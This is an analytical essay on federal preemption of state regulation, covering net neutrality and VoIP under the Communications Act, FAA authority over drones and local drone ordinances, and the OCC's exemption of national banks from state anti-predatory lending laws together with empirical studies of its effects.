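Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or favoring companies that pay them. After a federal appeals court threw out most of an earlier set of these rules in 2014, the FCC could impose them only with Title II authority, so in 2015 it classified broadband as a telecommunications service and issued new rules. In December 2017, under a chairman who opposed the rules, it reclassified broadband as an information service and repealed most of them. It also barred states from adopting any rule it had repealed or decided not to impose, or any stricter rule.

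In October 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification but struck down the ban on state rules, by two votes to one. The opinion, which Carolina Academic Press's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2020) reprints in edited form, describes the FCC's approach as a market-based, "light-touch" policy. The judges asked where Congress had given the FCC power to impose this policy on the states, but did not object to the policy itself.

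The FCC had first cited the impossibility exception, since internet traffic constantly crosses state lines. The majority answered that the exception lifts one limit on the FCC, the Act's protection of state authority over intrastate service. It does not give the FCC power to regulate a subject. The FCC would have had that power under Title II, but it had just taken broadband out of Title II.

The FCC had also cited the federal policy of not regulating information services. The majority replied that section 230's declaration about a free market is a statement of policy, which gives an agency no power to act. The forbearance provision does bind states, but it covers only telecommunications services, so the FCC could not use it after classifying broadband as an information service.

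Judge Williams, in dissent, argued that the FCC's choice between light and heavy regulation means little if each state can restore the heavy kind. An internet provider with a national network may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* similarly warns of "Death by Fifty State Regulatory Cuts". The majority partly addressed this serious practical objection by leaving the FCC free to argue that a particular state law conflicts with federal law. The objection explains why Congress might want to give the FCC the power to block state rules, but it does not show that Congress did.

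### California and New York

California adopted its own net neutrality law in September 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day. *Finally Naming the Duck?*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that Ajit Pai, then FCC chairman, cited the Eighth Circuit's new ruling on Charter in support of the suit. The state agreed not to enforce the law while *Mozilla* was pending. The Justice Department dropped its case in 2021 after the change of administration, but trade associations for internet providers continued theirs.

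They argued that even without the blanket ban, California's law conflicted with the FCC's decision that such rules do more harm than good. Cooper made a version of this argument, with Justice Thomas's opinion in mind, in *FCC's "Final Agency Action" to Restore Internet Freedom Preempts State Net Neutrality*. The 2017 order was a final decision with published reasons, unlike the informal policy in the Charter case.

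The Ninth Circuit rejected the providers' argument in January 2022, in *ACA Connects v. Bonta*. A formal decision against regulation can preempt state law only if the agency had power to regulate, and the FCC had given up its power to impose net neutrality rules when it reclassified broadband. The providers also pointed out that the Act forbids treating information services as common carriers, but the judges read that as a limit on the FCC, not on states. California has enforced its law since March 2021.

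New York went further and regulated prices. A 2021 law requires larger internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for $15 a month or a faster one for $20. A trial judge blocked it, partly because he thought it conflicted with the FCC's 2017 order. The Second Circuit reversed in April 2024, by two votes to one, in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James*. It followed *Mozilla* in finding that the order did not preempt the law. The majority also rejected the argument that the Communications Act reserves all regulation of interstate communication prices for the federal government, which would exclude the states whatever the FCC did, because the Act gives states too many roles. Judge Sullivan, dissenting, thought Congress had reserved those prices for the federal government in 1934. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, and the law took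 effect in January 2025. AT&T responded by withdrawing its wireless home internet service from the state.

### The end of federal net neutrality rules

The FCC put broadband back under Title II in April 2024 and restored its net neutrality rules. The Sixth Circuit struck them down on January 2, 2025. Because *Loper Bright* had ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, the judges interpreted the definitions themselves and concluded that broadband is an information service. The advocacy groups that supported the rules chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

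Until then, the FCC could recover its authority by reclassifying broadband when its majority changed. Now it probably needs an act of Congress to restore its rules and to gain the power, which it lacked in *Mozilla*, to stop states from writing their own. By winning the federal case, internet providers became more exposed to state regulation.

The Act lets the FCC preempt local barriers to telecommunications services, and a broadband company asked it to do so in a dispute with a Minneapolis suburb. The suburb replied that broadband is not a telecommunications service, according to Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*. A cable industry group maintains that the FCC's new rules to speed up construction can still stop states from regulating broadband prices, Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports. Courts that follow *Mozilla* would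 ask the group which section of the Act gives the FCC that power. They would ask the same question if the FCC tried to override state AI laws.

The federal government can still use grants to influence state regulation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, distributes federal grants for building broadband networks. In 2025 a California legislator shelved a bill modeled on New York's price law after, she said, the NTIA warned that the bill would cost the state its grant. California has since told the NTIA that it will accept its $1.8 billion but does not believe it must stop enforcing its net neutrality law, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*. A state can refuse a grant condition by giving up the money, but it has no such choice under preemption.

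### Why the results differed

| | Vonage, 2004 | Charter, 2018 | Broadband, 2017 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declared state rules preempted | FCC | Eighth Circuit, with FCC support | FCC |
| Class of service | Undecided | Information service | Information service |
| Main basis | Impossibility exception, plus conflict with federal policy | Policy of non-regulation | Impossibility exception and policy of non-regulation |
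| FCC's own power over the subject | Full if Vonage was a carrier, limited if not | Limited | Mostly given up |
| Result | State telephone regulation displaced | State telephone regulation displaced in seven states | Ban struck down |

The FCC avoided saying how much power it had by not deciding whether Vonage was a carrier or an information service. Half of its argument assumed that Vonage was a carrier, in which case the FCC had Title II authority and had already used it to abolish the kind of rules that Minnesota wanted to apply. That half is consistent with *Mozilla* because it bases preemption on a power to regulate. The other half assumed that Vonage sold an information service and relied on the policy of non-regulation, an argument that later failed for broadband. The FCC would have had to choose between the two classifications if it had finished its proceeding.

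In the Charter case, the Eighth Circuit made the FCC's choice for it and put cable VoIP in the class where the agency's power is weakest, yet still found preemption. That is hard to reconcile with *Mozilla*. The best defense of the ruling is that the FCC has some authority over internet calls because they connect to a telephone network it regulates, and it has used that authority for 911 and universal service. But the power to require emergency calling does not obviously include the power to stop states from licensing companies or reviewing their service. Another appeals court facing the same question today would have good reason to reject the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, at least for fixed service. The 2004 order would be harder to overturn because it rests partly on a factual finding about callers' locations, although phones and apps can now locate people much better than they could then.

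### The old network is disappearing

Telephone companies are replacing their traditional networks with internet-based ones, so a question that once concerned a few hundred thousand Vonage customers will soon affect nearly all voice calls. In late 2025 the FCC asked whether it must classify VoIP as a telecommunications service before it can set rules for how internet-based phone networks connect to one another (Dori 2025). The consumer group Public Knowledge (2026) argues that it must. The FCC's ancillary authority over internet calls depends on its authority over traditional phone service, and on this view it will end when that service does. The argument is strongest for rules about connections between networks. Some other duties, such as 911, would survive because Congress wrote them directly into statute.

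The Communications Workers of America, a union, petitioned the FCC in May 2026 to classify VoIP under Title II. Phone companies have usually opposed this, but the law firm Roth Jackson's *VoIP, Title II and the Briar Patch* suggests that Title II classification may be safer for them than state-by-state regulation if the FCC combines it with forbearance. The FCC would then have the power to regulate and a clear statutory basis for keeping states from enforcing the requirements it waived.

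The FCC has instead continued to claim preemption without deciding how to classify internet calls. State regulators object in the *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* that a February 2026 proposal raises the possibility of preempting all state oversight of companies that carry calls between internet-based and traditional networks. Earlier this year the FCC also adopted a final rule that makes state requirements subject to preemption if they conflict with its process for ending old phone services.

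The FCC used that position against California on November 20. It had approved AT&T's request to begin ending copper-line service at more than 184,000 locations, but California's stricter standards for an adequate replacement kept AT&T from proceeding. The FCC preempted the state's rules (Neenan 2026, *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules*). Its legal position is stronger here than it was on broadband, because traditional phone service falls under Title II and the Act requires carriers to get the FCC's approval before they discontinue it. But many customers who lose a copper line will move to internet-based phone service, which the FCC has still not classified.

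## Did federal control of airspace keep states and cities from regulating drones?

Federal law kept states and cities from deciding how drones fly, but it left them free to punish most of the harm that people do with drones. Unlike the FCC with broadband, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, never gave up its power over drones. From 2007 it treated commercial drone flights as forbidden, and it had no general rule for them until 2016, so drone companies in those years complained of too much federal control. The gaps in federal regulation involved narrower problems, such as keeping drones away from refineries and stopping a hostile drone in flight.

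### Who controls the air near the ground?

Congress has declared that the federal government has "exclusive sovereignty" over US airspace, and it has given citizens a right to travel through navigable airspace. The FAA must write rules for the safety of aircraft, the efficient use of airspace and the protection of people on the ground. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that "exclusive sovereignty" does not stop states from passing valid laws that affect aviation, and no statute expressly bars states from regulating drones in general. The Airline Deregulation Act protects only federally authorized air carriers, which include some drone delivery companies.

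Courts have inferred further limits on state and local regulation from federal aviation law. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a city's night curfew on jets. The majority reasoned that safety, efficiency and the protection of people on the ground depend on one another and need a single set of federal rules. Several appeals courts have since held that federal law occupies the field of aviation safety.

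Those cases involved airplanes, which must generally stay at least 1,000 feet above the buildings in a city and 500 feet from people and structures elsewhere. The aviation statute defines navigable airspace as the air above the minimum altitudes set by the FAA, plus the air needed for takeoff and landing. Most drones fly below 400 feet, so one could argue that they are under the navigable airspace, where a landowner's rights are strongest. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about military planes that flew low over a chicken farm, the Supreme Court held that landowners own at least as much of the air above their land as they can occupy or use, but it did not say how high that is. The FAA maintains that the navigable airspace for drones reaches the ground because it has set no minimum altitude for them.

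Judges have mostly avoided choosing between these views. In 2016 a federal judge in Connecticut enforced the FAA's subpoenas about a teenager who had posted videos of one drone fitted with a handgun and another with a flamethrower, but the judge doubted that Congress had meant to regulate everything that flies on a person's own land. A Kentucky man shot down a drone he said was over his yard, and its owner asked a federal court to rule that the drone had been in federal airspace. The judge dismissed the case in 2017 because it was an ordinary state-law dispute over trespass and property damage. In 2020 GAO reported to Congress that the question was still unsettled.

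### A ban without a rule

In 1981 the FAA published a circular asking hobbyists to fly model aircraft below 400 feet and away from crowds. Compliance was voluntary. Some businesses later took the circular as permission to fly small drones for money.

The FAA rejected that reading in *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), a policy notice declaring that nobody could fly a drone "without specific authority". Government agencies could apply for a certificate, and hobbyists could rely on the 1981 circular. Companies needed an airworthiness certificate, but the FAA was issuing only experimental ones, which did not allow flights for pay, and had issued five. A hobbyist could therefore photograph a house from the air for fun, but in the FAA's view the same flight was illegal if a real estate agent paid for it. The agency did not put this policy through the process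 for making a binding rule.

Raphael Pirker's case tested the FAA's authority. In October 2011 he flew a small foam drone around the University of Virginia to make a video for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to dodge. It fined him $10,000 under an old regulation against flying an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner".

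The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) hears appeals from FAA penalties, and one of its administrative law judges, Patrick Geraghty, threw out the fine in March 2014. He found that no enforceable rule applied to model aircraft when Pirker flew. According to his findings, reproduced in GPS World's *FAA Enforcement Action Dimissed against Commercial Drone User* (2014), the 2007 notice was either a policy statement, which binds nobody, or an invalid attempt to make a rule without the required procedure. The FAA appealed the next day, which suspended the ruling.

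In November 2014, the full board reversed Geraghty in *Huerta v. Pirker*. Congress had defined an aircraft as any contrivance used to fly in the air, and the board saw no exception for small or unmanned ones. Geraghty had objected that this would make a paper airplane an aircraft. The board admitted that the definition was broad but found it clear. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting fault.

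In *Pirker*, the NTSB approved only the use of the recklessness rule, though people often cite the case as confirming the FAA's control over drones. The NTSB expressly said that the 2007 notice did not settle the case, and it never decided whether the ban on commercial flights was lawful. The D.C. Circuit also avoided that question in 2014, when it dismissed a challenge by a Texas group that used drones to search for missing people, because the FAA's email telling the group to stop had no legal effect. The commercial ban thus rested mainly on the FAA's assertion of authority, which many companies obeyed although no court ruled on whether they had to.

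Congress had meanwhile ordered the FAA to write rules. A February 2012 law required the agency to integrate drones safely into the airspace by September 30, 2015 (Werfelman 2012, *Joining In*). The law also let the government approve low-risk flights before the rules were ready and barred the FAA from writing new rules for hobbyists who met certain conditions. The FAA approved its first commercial flights under this law, for film companies, in September 2014, and then approved thousands of others case by case.

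The FAA proposed a general rule for drones under 55 pounds in February 2015. The final rule, Part 107, took effect on August 29, 2016, eleven months after Congress's deadline. It let anyone with a new kind of pilot's certificate fly drones commercially, normally below 400 feet and within sight of the pilot or an observer. Flights beyond visual range still need special permission. The FAA's general rule for them was under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

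### What states and cities did in the meantime

States began passing drone laws before Part 107. In 2013 Florida restricted police use of drones without a warrant, and Texas limited the use of drones for surveillance of private property. In 2015 California extended its privacy law to people who fly a drone over private land to record what happens there. The same year its legislature passed a bill that would have made it a trespass to fly a drone below 350 feet over someone's land without permission. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it, arguing that it would expose hobbyists and approved commercial users to costly lawsuits. By July 2023 at least 44 states had passed drone laws, some of which covered firefighting and smuggling into prisons.

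The FAA responded in December 2015 with a fact sheet on state and local drone laws, summarized in sUAS News' *FAA Issues Fact Sheet on State and Local UAS Laws* (2015). The FAA recommended that states and cities consult it before restricting altitude or flight paths or requiring special equipment or training. It treated zoning, privacy, trespass and police operations as normal subjects for state law. But it had just required drone owners to register with it, and it declared that no state or city could add its own registration requirement without FAA approval.

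The FAA declined to put a preemption clause in Part 107, reasoning that preemption disputes depended on the facts of each case. In April 2016 the Senate passed a bill that would have expressly overridden state and local laws on drone operation, but the version enacted that July omitted the provision. A later proposal to reserve the lowest 200 feet of airspace for state and local regulation also failed.

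### Newton's four provisions

Newton, a suburb of Boston, adopted a drone ordinance in December 2016, mainly to protect residents' privacy. It set a $50 fine for violations after one warning. Michael Singer, a physician with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged four provisions, and Judge William Young struck them all down in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017).

Singer argued that federal law left no room for state or local regulation of drones. Young disagreed, because the FAA had written in the introduction to Part 107 that states might be better placed to handle issues such as privacy. Newton argued that the same passage gave cities permission to regulate alongside the FAA. Young rejected that argument too, and asked whether each provision conflicted with federal law.

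Newton required every drone owner to register with the city clerk. Young relied on the FAA's statement that any registration requirement besides the federal one needed its approval, which Newton had never sought. Four months earlier, the D.C. Circuit had thrown out federal registration for model aircraft because Congress had barred the FAA from regulating them. This gave Newton a good argument that cities could fill the void for hobby drones, but Young did not decide whether they could, because Newton's requirement covered all drones. Until Congress restored federal registration that December, neither the FAA nor Newton could make hobbyists in the city register their drones, which left a small and brief regulatory gap.

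Two other provisions required a pilot to get a private landowner's consent to fly under 400 feet, and the city's consent to fly over its property at any height. Part 107 generally keeps drones below 400 feet, so a drone without permission had almost nowhere in Newton to fly. Young concluded that the two provisions together amounted to a ban, which defeated Congress's instruction to integrate drones into the airspace. The provision on city property also failed on its own because it had no height limit and so reached air that airplanes use.

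The last provision barred flights beyond the operator's sight. The federal rule was similar, but unlike Newton's, it let a separate observer watch the drone in some cases and allowed the FAA to waive the requirement. Young treated this as a conflict, but he relied largely on cases holding that federal law occupies the field of aviation safety, including one that struck down a Rhode Island law requiring drug tests for airline pilots. His reasoning would probably have invalidated even a local rule identical to the FAA's.

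The ordinance's bans on using a drone for surveillance, intruding where people reasonably expect privacy, or interfering with manned aircraft remained in force because Singer had not challenged them. Young said Newton could rewrite the provisions he struck down. The city appealed and then dropped the appeal, according to Rupprecht Law, so the case produced no appellate precedent. An article in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, warned that Young had not held that federal law displaces every state law on airspace or said how low federal airspace goes.

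The registration ruling is the weakest of the four today. Young deferred to the fact sheet under a doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed in 2019, and the FAA has since changed its position on registration. The two permission requirements would probably fail again regardless of what the fact sheet said, because they would have closed almost all of the city to drones.

### What state law survived

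In 2023, the Fifth Circuit ruled more favorably for the states in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*. Texas restricts drone photography of people or private property for surveillance, and bars many drones from flying below 400 feet over places such as prisons, refineries and large stadiums. Journalists argued that the law violated the First Amendment and that federal law preempted it. The court rejected both arguments, finding on preemption that federal law allows for some state regulation of drones, particularly to protect privacy and critical infrastructure. Texas could therefore restrict low flights over particular sites, although Newton could not restrict them across an entire city.

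Earlier that year the FAA had issued its own revision, *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023). Some readers had taken the 2015 advice to "consult" as a sign that states could regulate drone safety with the FAA's agreement. The FAA denied this in the new version. It claimed exclusive authority over aviation safety and airspace efficiency at every altitude, so a state may not even copy a federal safety rule and enforce it as its own. But it also wrote that its authority is defined by subject, not by region of the air, and it listed many things states may do.

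| FAA's 2023 view: federal law preempts | FAA's 2023 view: states may generally do this |
|---|---|
| Licenses and safety training for drone pilots | Registration that has no bearing on safety |
| Altitude or route limits meant to protect people from crashes | Rules on where drones may take off and land |
| A citywide flight ban to protect privacy | Privacy limits on low flights over places such as schools and parks |
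| Mandatory safety equipment, such as software that keeps drones out of an area | Laws against voyeurism, harassment, trespass and smuggling into prisons |
| Blocking all drones over a broad range of facilities | Narrow security limits at low altitude that let drones pass higher up |

On this view, the purpose of a state law matters. A limit on flights over a school may survive if the state wants to protect children's privacy and fail if it wants to protect them from falling drones, even if the wording is identical. This gives states a reason to describe safety rules as privacy rules. Delivery companies with federal authority to carry goods between states have more protection from state regulation than hobbyists, because they can also invoke the Airline Deregulation Act.

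The FAA was giving its own reading of the law, and after *Loper Bright* a judge may disagree with it. Even so, that reading shows that the agency claims authority over much less than all drone regulation. Some limits on cities came from their own states. Michigan and Arizona, for example, passed laws in 2016 that bar most local drone ordinances, so a city there could lose a case on state law alone.

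### Privacy without federal rules

In 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, led more than 100 organizations and experts in petitioning the FAA for privacy rules on drones. The FAA refused in November 2014, saying privacy was not an immediate safety concern, but promised to consider it when writing its small-drone rule. In its February 2015 proposal for that rule, however, the agency said privacy was out of scope. EPIC then argued in the D.C. Circuit that Congress's order to integrate drones safely also covered privacy hazards.

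The court never decided whether EPIC was right. In 2016 it dismissed *EPIC v. FAA* because the group had missed the deadline to challenge the 2014 refusal and could not yet challenge a proposed rule. EPIC tried again after Part 107 became final, but in 2018 the court held that the group had not shown that the rule injured it or its members. Companies and privacy groups convened by the Commerce Department wrote voluntary guidelines in 2016.

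Federal officials considered drone privacy rules and declined to write any, as the FCC did with internet calls, but the FAA told states to use their own law. Although no federal rule specifically covers drone privacy, states regulate it a good deal, so there is no regulatory gap. States lost the simplest protection, which is letting residents keep all drones out of the air above their homes. But states can still punish spying, and the FAA accepts that they may penalize low flights that substantially interfere with an owner's use of the land.

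### The ten-year wait over sensitive sites

The gap was clearer for refineries, power plants and similar sites. In section 2209 of a July 2016 act, Congress ordered the FAA to create a process by January 2017 for operators of these sites to request restrictions on nearby drone flights. The FAA missed that deadline and a second one that Congress set in 2018. It published its first proposal on May 6, 2026, which DroneXL (2026) counts as nine years late.

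Under the proposal, *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), a site in one of 16 sectors, such as energy or chemicals, would have to show that drones threaten its safety or security to get flights near it restricted. The FAA would publish each request and take comments for at least 30 days. An approved restriction would last five years, though certain operators that meet federal safety and identification rules could still cross the area after giving notice. The agency estimated that it could receive about 9,200 applications over five years. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) extended the comment period past its original July deadline, and no final rule has been reported.

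The risk was real. In July 2020 officials found a drone trailing thick copper wire near a Pennsylvania electrical substation, apparently an attempt to cause a short circuit. But the FAA concedes that a flight restriction would not necessarily deter someone who meant to do harm. It would mainly steer law-abiding pilots away and help police recognize the others. Some sites had protection despite the delay. The FAA could already restrict flights over military bases and other federal sites for security reasons, states could prosecute people who used drones to smuggle goods into prisons, and Texas had its own limits. A private refinery, however, had no dependable way to obtain a no-fly zone. If its state passed a law, the refinery could not be sure how much of it would survive, and the federal process that would have removed the doubt did not exist.

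### Who may stop a drone in flight?

Until December 2025, state and local police had very limited power to bring down a dangerous drone. Federal criminal and communications laws were a bigger obstacle than preemption. Destroying an aircraft is a federal crime, and drones count as aircraft. Communications law forbids jamming a drone's radio link, and wiretap law made some ways of tracking drones legally doubtful. Congress had exempted only parts of the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security from these laws. A state could make it a crime to fly a drone over a stadium, but its police could usually do little until they found the pilot.

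This became a national issue in November and December 2024, when people in New Jersey reported large drones at night, some near a military research site. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, about 100 of which seemed worth pursuing. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, airplanes, helicopters and stars. The FAA temporarily restricted drone flights over parts of the state, and Governor Phil Murphy asked Washington to give states more power to respond. In January 2025 the White House said that the FAA had authorized many of the drones, for research and other purposes.

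New Jersey's police lacked the power to disable a drone, but the sightings are weak evidence that this caused harm. Police who fired at or jammed lights in the sky might have endangered a passenger plane. The sightings are a better reason to give states the means to identify what is flying.

Congress gave state and local agencies both kinds of power in the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense law of December 2025. Police and prison agencies whose officers have federal training and certification may now jam, seize or destroy a drone that threatens protected people, events or sites, including critical infrastructure. The Justice and Homeland Security departments issued an interim rule in 2026 to implement the act. *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that the FCC waived some of its rules so that agencies could buy and use approved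 equipment before it had gone through normal testing.

All training must go through an FBI center in Huntsville, Alabama, and by July 2026 officers from only 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies had completed the course on disabling drones. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) urged the government to open more sites, which the attorney general already has the power to do.

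In late November 2026 the Justice Department concluded that police may use radar, cameras, acoustic sensors and most radio-frequency tools to find drones without breaking federal surveillance law. Wilkinson (2026), in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*, notes that the opinion did not extend to disabling drones, so a police department that spots a hostile drone but has no officers certified to disable it must still call someone who is.

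## Do these gaps do harm, and are they ever justified?

Fraud in commodity options spread after the states lost their authority in 1974, but nobody can measure how much of it state regulators would have prevented, because no comparable sellers remained under state control. Mortgage lending offers better evidence because economists could compare two groups of lenders. In 2004 a federal agency exempted one group from state laws against abusive loans, while its competitors still had to obey them.

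Researchers found that the exempt lenders made riskier loans, and that those loans probably defaulted more often in part of the market. Defenders of preemption can point to air travel. Congress ended federal control of fares and barred the states from replacing it, which left travelers billions of dollars a year better off.

### How national banks escaped state lending laws

A US bank can operate under a state charter or a national one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks. Independent companies that take no deposits also make many mortgages, and they must follow state lending law.

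Subprime lending, or lending to borrowers with weak credit, grew quickly from the late 1990s. Some of these loans had terms that could trap a borrower. A prepayment penalty, a charge for paying off a loan early, makes it expensive to refinance at a lower rate. A balloon payment is a large sum due at the end of the loan. With negative amortization, the monthly payment does not cover the interest, so the debt grows. Congress had restricted such terms in 1994, but only for the most expensive loans, about 1 percent of the subprime market. North Carolina passed a broader law in 1999, and 20 states and the District of Columbia had laws stricter than the federal one by January 2007.

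In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subprime lending subsidiary. The OCC's general rule, which took effect in February 2004, exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from state limits on interest rates, repayment schedules, loan size and most other credit terms. State laws on matters such as contracts, debt collection and crime still applied if they affected banking only incidentally.

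The OCC's rule barred national banks from making loans based mainly on a home's value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and its examiners could order a bank to change its practices. But the OCC did not replace the state limits on prepayment penalties and balloon payments with anything comparable. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) describes the federal system as less strict and less transparent, because regulators relied on non-binding guidelines and bank examinations.

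The U.S. Supreme Court considered the exemption for subsidiaries in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007). Wachovia's state-chartered mortgage company had registered with Michigan's regulators but gave up its registration after becoming a subsidiary of the national bank. Michigan then said the company could no longer lend in the state. The company won 5–3. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds Federal Law Preempts State Regulation* quotes Justice Ginsburg's reasoning that a national bank may make mortgage loans through a subsidiary on the terms that govern the bank itself, and that state law may not significantly impair this power. Because she found that the National Bank Act itself preempted state law, the Court did not have to decide how much weight the OCC's rule deserved. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress had never given state-chartered companies this immunity.

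Under *Watters*, a subprime lender could leave state supervision by selling itself to a national bank. The Court set a limit two years later, after the subprime market had collapsed, in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for lending records because their published data suggested that minority borrowers were paying more. Nobody disputed that New York's law against lending discrimination bound the banks, but the OCC argued that only it could enforce that law against them. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that a state may sue a national bank to enforce a law that federal law has not preempted, but that its attorney general may not issue his own subpoenas for the bank's records.

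### What happened to the loans?

*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) studies about 7 million mortgages from 2002 to 2005 that financial firms had packaged into securities. In states with strong lending laws, it measures how national banks' loans changed after the OCC's rule exempted the banks from those laws, then subtracts the change among other lenders in the same county and month. A local housing boom would affect both groups, so the remaining difference is more likely to come from the exemption.

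National banks became about 15 percentage points more likely than other lenders to attach a prepayment penalty, a large change when about 32 percent of loans had one. The penalty period grew by four months, compared with an average of eight. National banks also made more loans with adjustable rates, negative amortization or balloon payments. They made relatively fewer interest-only loans, which the state laws had not restricted. This supports the view that the exemption caused the shift, because national banks moved toward the terms it newly allowed.

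The researchers then ran a stricter test that also subtracted the difference between national banks and other lenders in states without such laws. The effect on prepayment penalties shrank but did not disappear. In the simpler test, the average credit score of national banks' borrowers had fallen by 41 points relative to other lenders' borrowers. In the stricter test it fell by only about 10, so most of that decline seems to have had little to do with state law.

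Lenders still bound by state law changed too. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors began to offer more interest-only and adjustable-rate loans, which state law allowed. Those competitors' loans were about 3.5 percent more likely to default. Exempting some lenders from a state law can therefore weaken its effect on the lenders it still covers. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), keeps the main findings on prepayment penalties and competition, and adds that the competitors attracted borrowers with low introductory rates.

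To study defaults, Ding and colleagues followed about 1.1 million loans and counted a loan as seriously delinquent if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, adjusting for borrowers' credit scores, house prices and local unemployment.

Before the exemption, for example, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in states without them. For loans made in 2004, the odds were only 14 percent lower, so the relative odds rose from 0.65 to 0.86, a factor of 1.32. For independent companies, which still had to follow state law, the same measure rose by a factor of 1.10. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.2, so the researchers attributed a 20 percent increase in the odds of default to preemption.

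| Type of loan | Share of sample | Change in odds of default attributed to preemption, 2004 loans | Same, 2005–2006 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | 17% | +20% | +20% |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | 31% | +1% | 0% |
| Fixed-rate purchase | 13% | +2% | −10% |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | 38% | −23% | −31% |

The harm is clear in only one of the four loan types. Among adjustable-rate purchase loans, the largest group, national banks' loans held up better than those of independent companies after the exemption. Ding and colleagues suggest that state laws covered refinancing more fully than purchases, so the exemption changed less for purchase loans. North Carolina's law, for example, covered only refinancing. That is a sensible explanation for finding no harm, but not for why the independents' purchase loans got so much worse.

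The journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), again found that preemption raised default risk. Its results were most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the earlier report had found almost no effect. The researchers called their findings initial evidence. Both versions found effects on refinancing, but for different kinds of loan, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

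About 8.7 percent of the fixed-rate refinancing loans that national banks made in 2005 and 2006 in states with strong laws became seriously delinquent. Even if preemption raised the odds of serious delinquency by 20 percent, the rate without it would have been about 7.4 percent, a difference of only about one loan in every 75.

The studies may also miss some of the harm. If competition from national banks made independent companies' loans worse, as Di Maggio and colleagues found, comparing the two groups understates the effect of preemption. The default study also left out loans that were paid off or foreclosed on before December 2006. Neither study could measure how much home equity borrowers lost to high fees and forced refinancing while keeping their homes.

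### How much of the foreclosure crisis does this explain?

The exemption covered a growing part of the market. In states with strong lending laws, the share of high-cost loans outside the reach of those laws rose from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007, according to Ding and colleagues. These figures include loans by federal savings institutions, which a different agency had exempted in 1996. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group for stricter lending laws, reports that national banks' share of the subprime market in states with stricter laws rose from 9 to 20 percent. Some of that growth came from banks buying independent companies. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC also moved to national charters in 2004, though they may have had other reasons too.

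But state law did not make the lenders it still covered safe. In states with strong laws, independent companies had to follow those laws and national banks did not. Yet 29 percent of the adjustable-rate refinancing loans that the independents made in 2005 and 2006 became seriously delinquent, compared with 18 percent of the national banks' loans. Many of the worst loans came from lenders that the OCC's rule never covered, so the rule cannot have been the main cause of the crisis.

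Preemption also had benefits during the boom. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani 2016) estimates that it raised annual lending by 11 percent between 2004 and 2006 and increased local employment in businesses such as shops and restaurants by 2.2 percent. Delinquencies fell at first, probably because borrowers could refinance or sell while house prices were rising. These effects all reversed after the boom. The extra credit may have helped some families buy homes that they kept, but nothing in the study suggests that communities came out ahead overall.

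Whalen's 2004 study for the OCC, *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements*, found less cause for concern. It examined how bank share prices moved when the agency announced its decisions. Small companies lending in several states seemed to benefit most, which suggests that state laws had burdened them more than large banks. The study found little evidence that investors expected state-chartered banks to suffer. But it came from the agency that wrote the rule, and share prices in 2003 and 2004 reflect what investors expected to earn, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to borrowers. The point about small lenders is still fair. Other research reviewed by Di Maggio and colleagues found that subprime lending was lower in states with strong laws, so those laws may also have denied credit to some people who would have repaid it.

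### The case for leaving an industry to neither government

Supporters of preemption usually begin with the cost of conflicting state rules, which falls hardest on small companies because they have fewer sales to spread it over. One large or determined state can also set terms for everyone if making a separate version of a product for that state costs too much. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, and no other state had a similar law in force. Manufacturers feared that other states would follow, and Congress overrode Vermont's law in 2016, within weeks of its taking effect.

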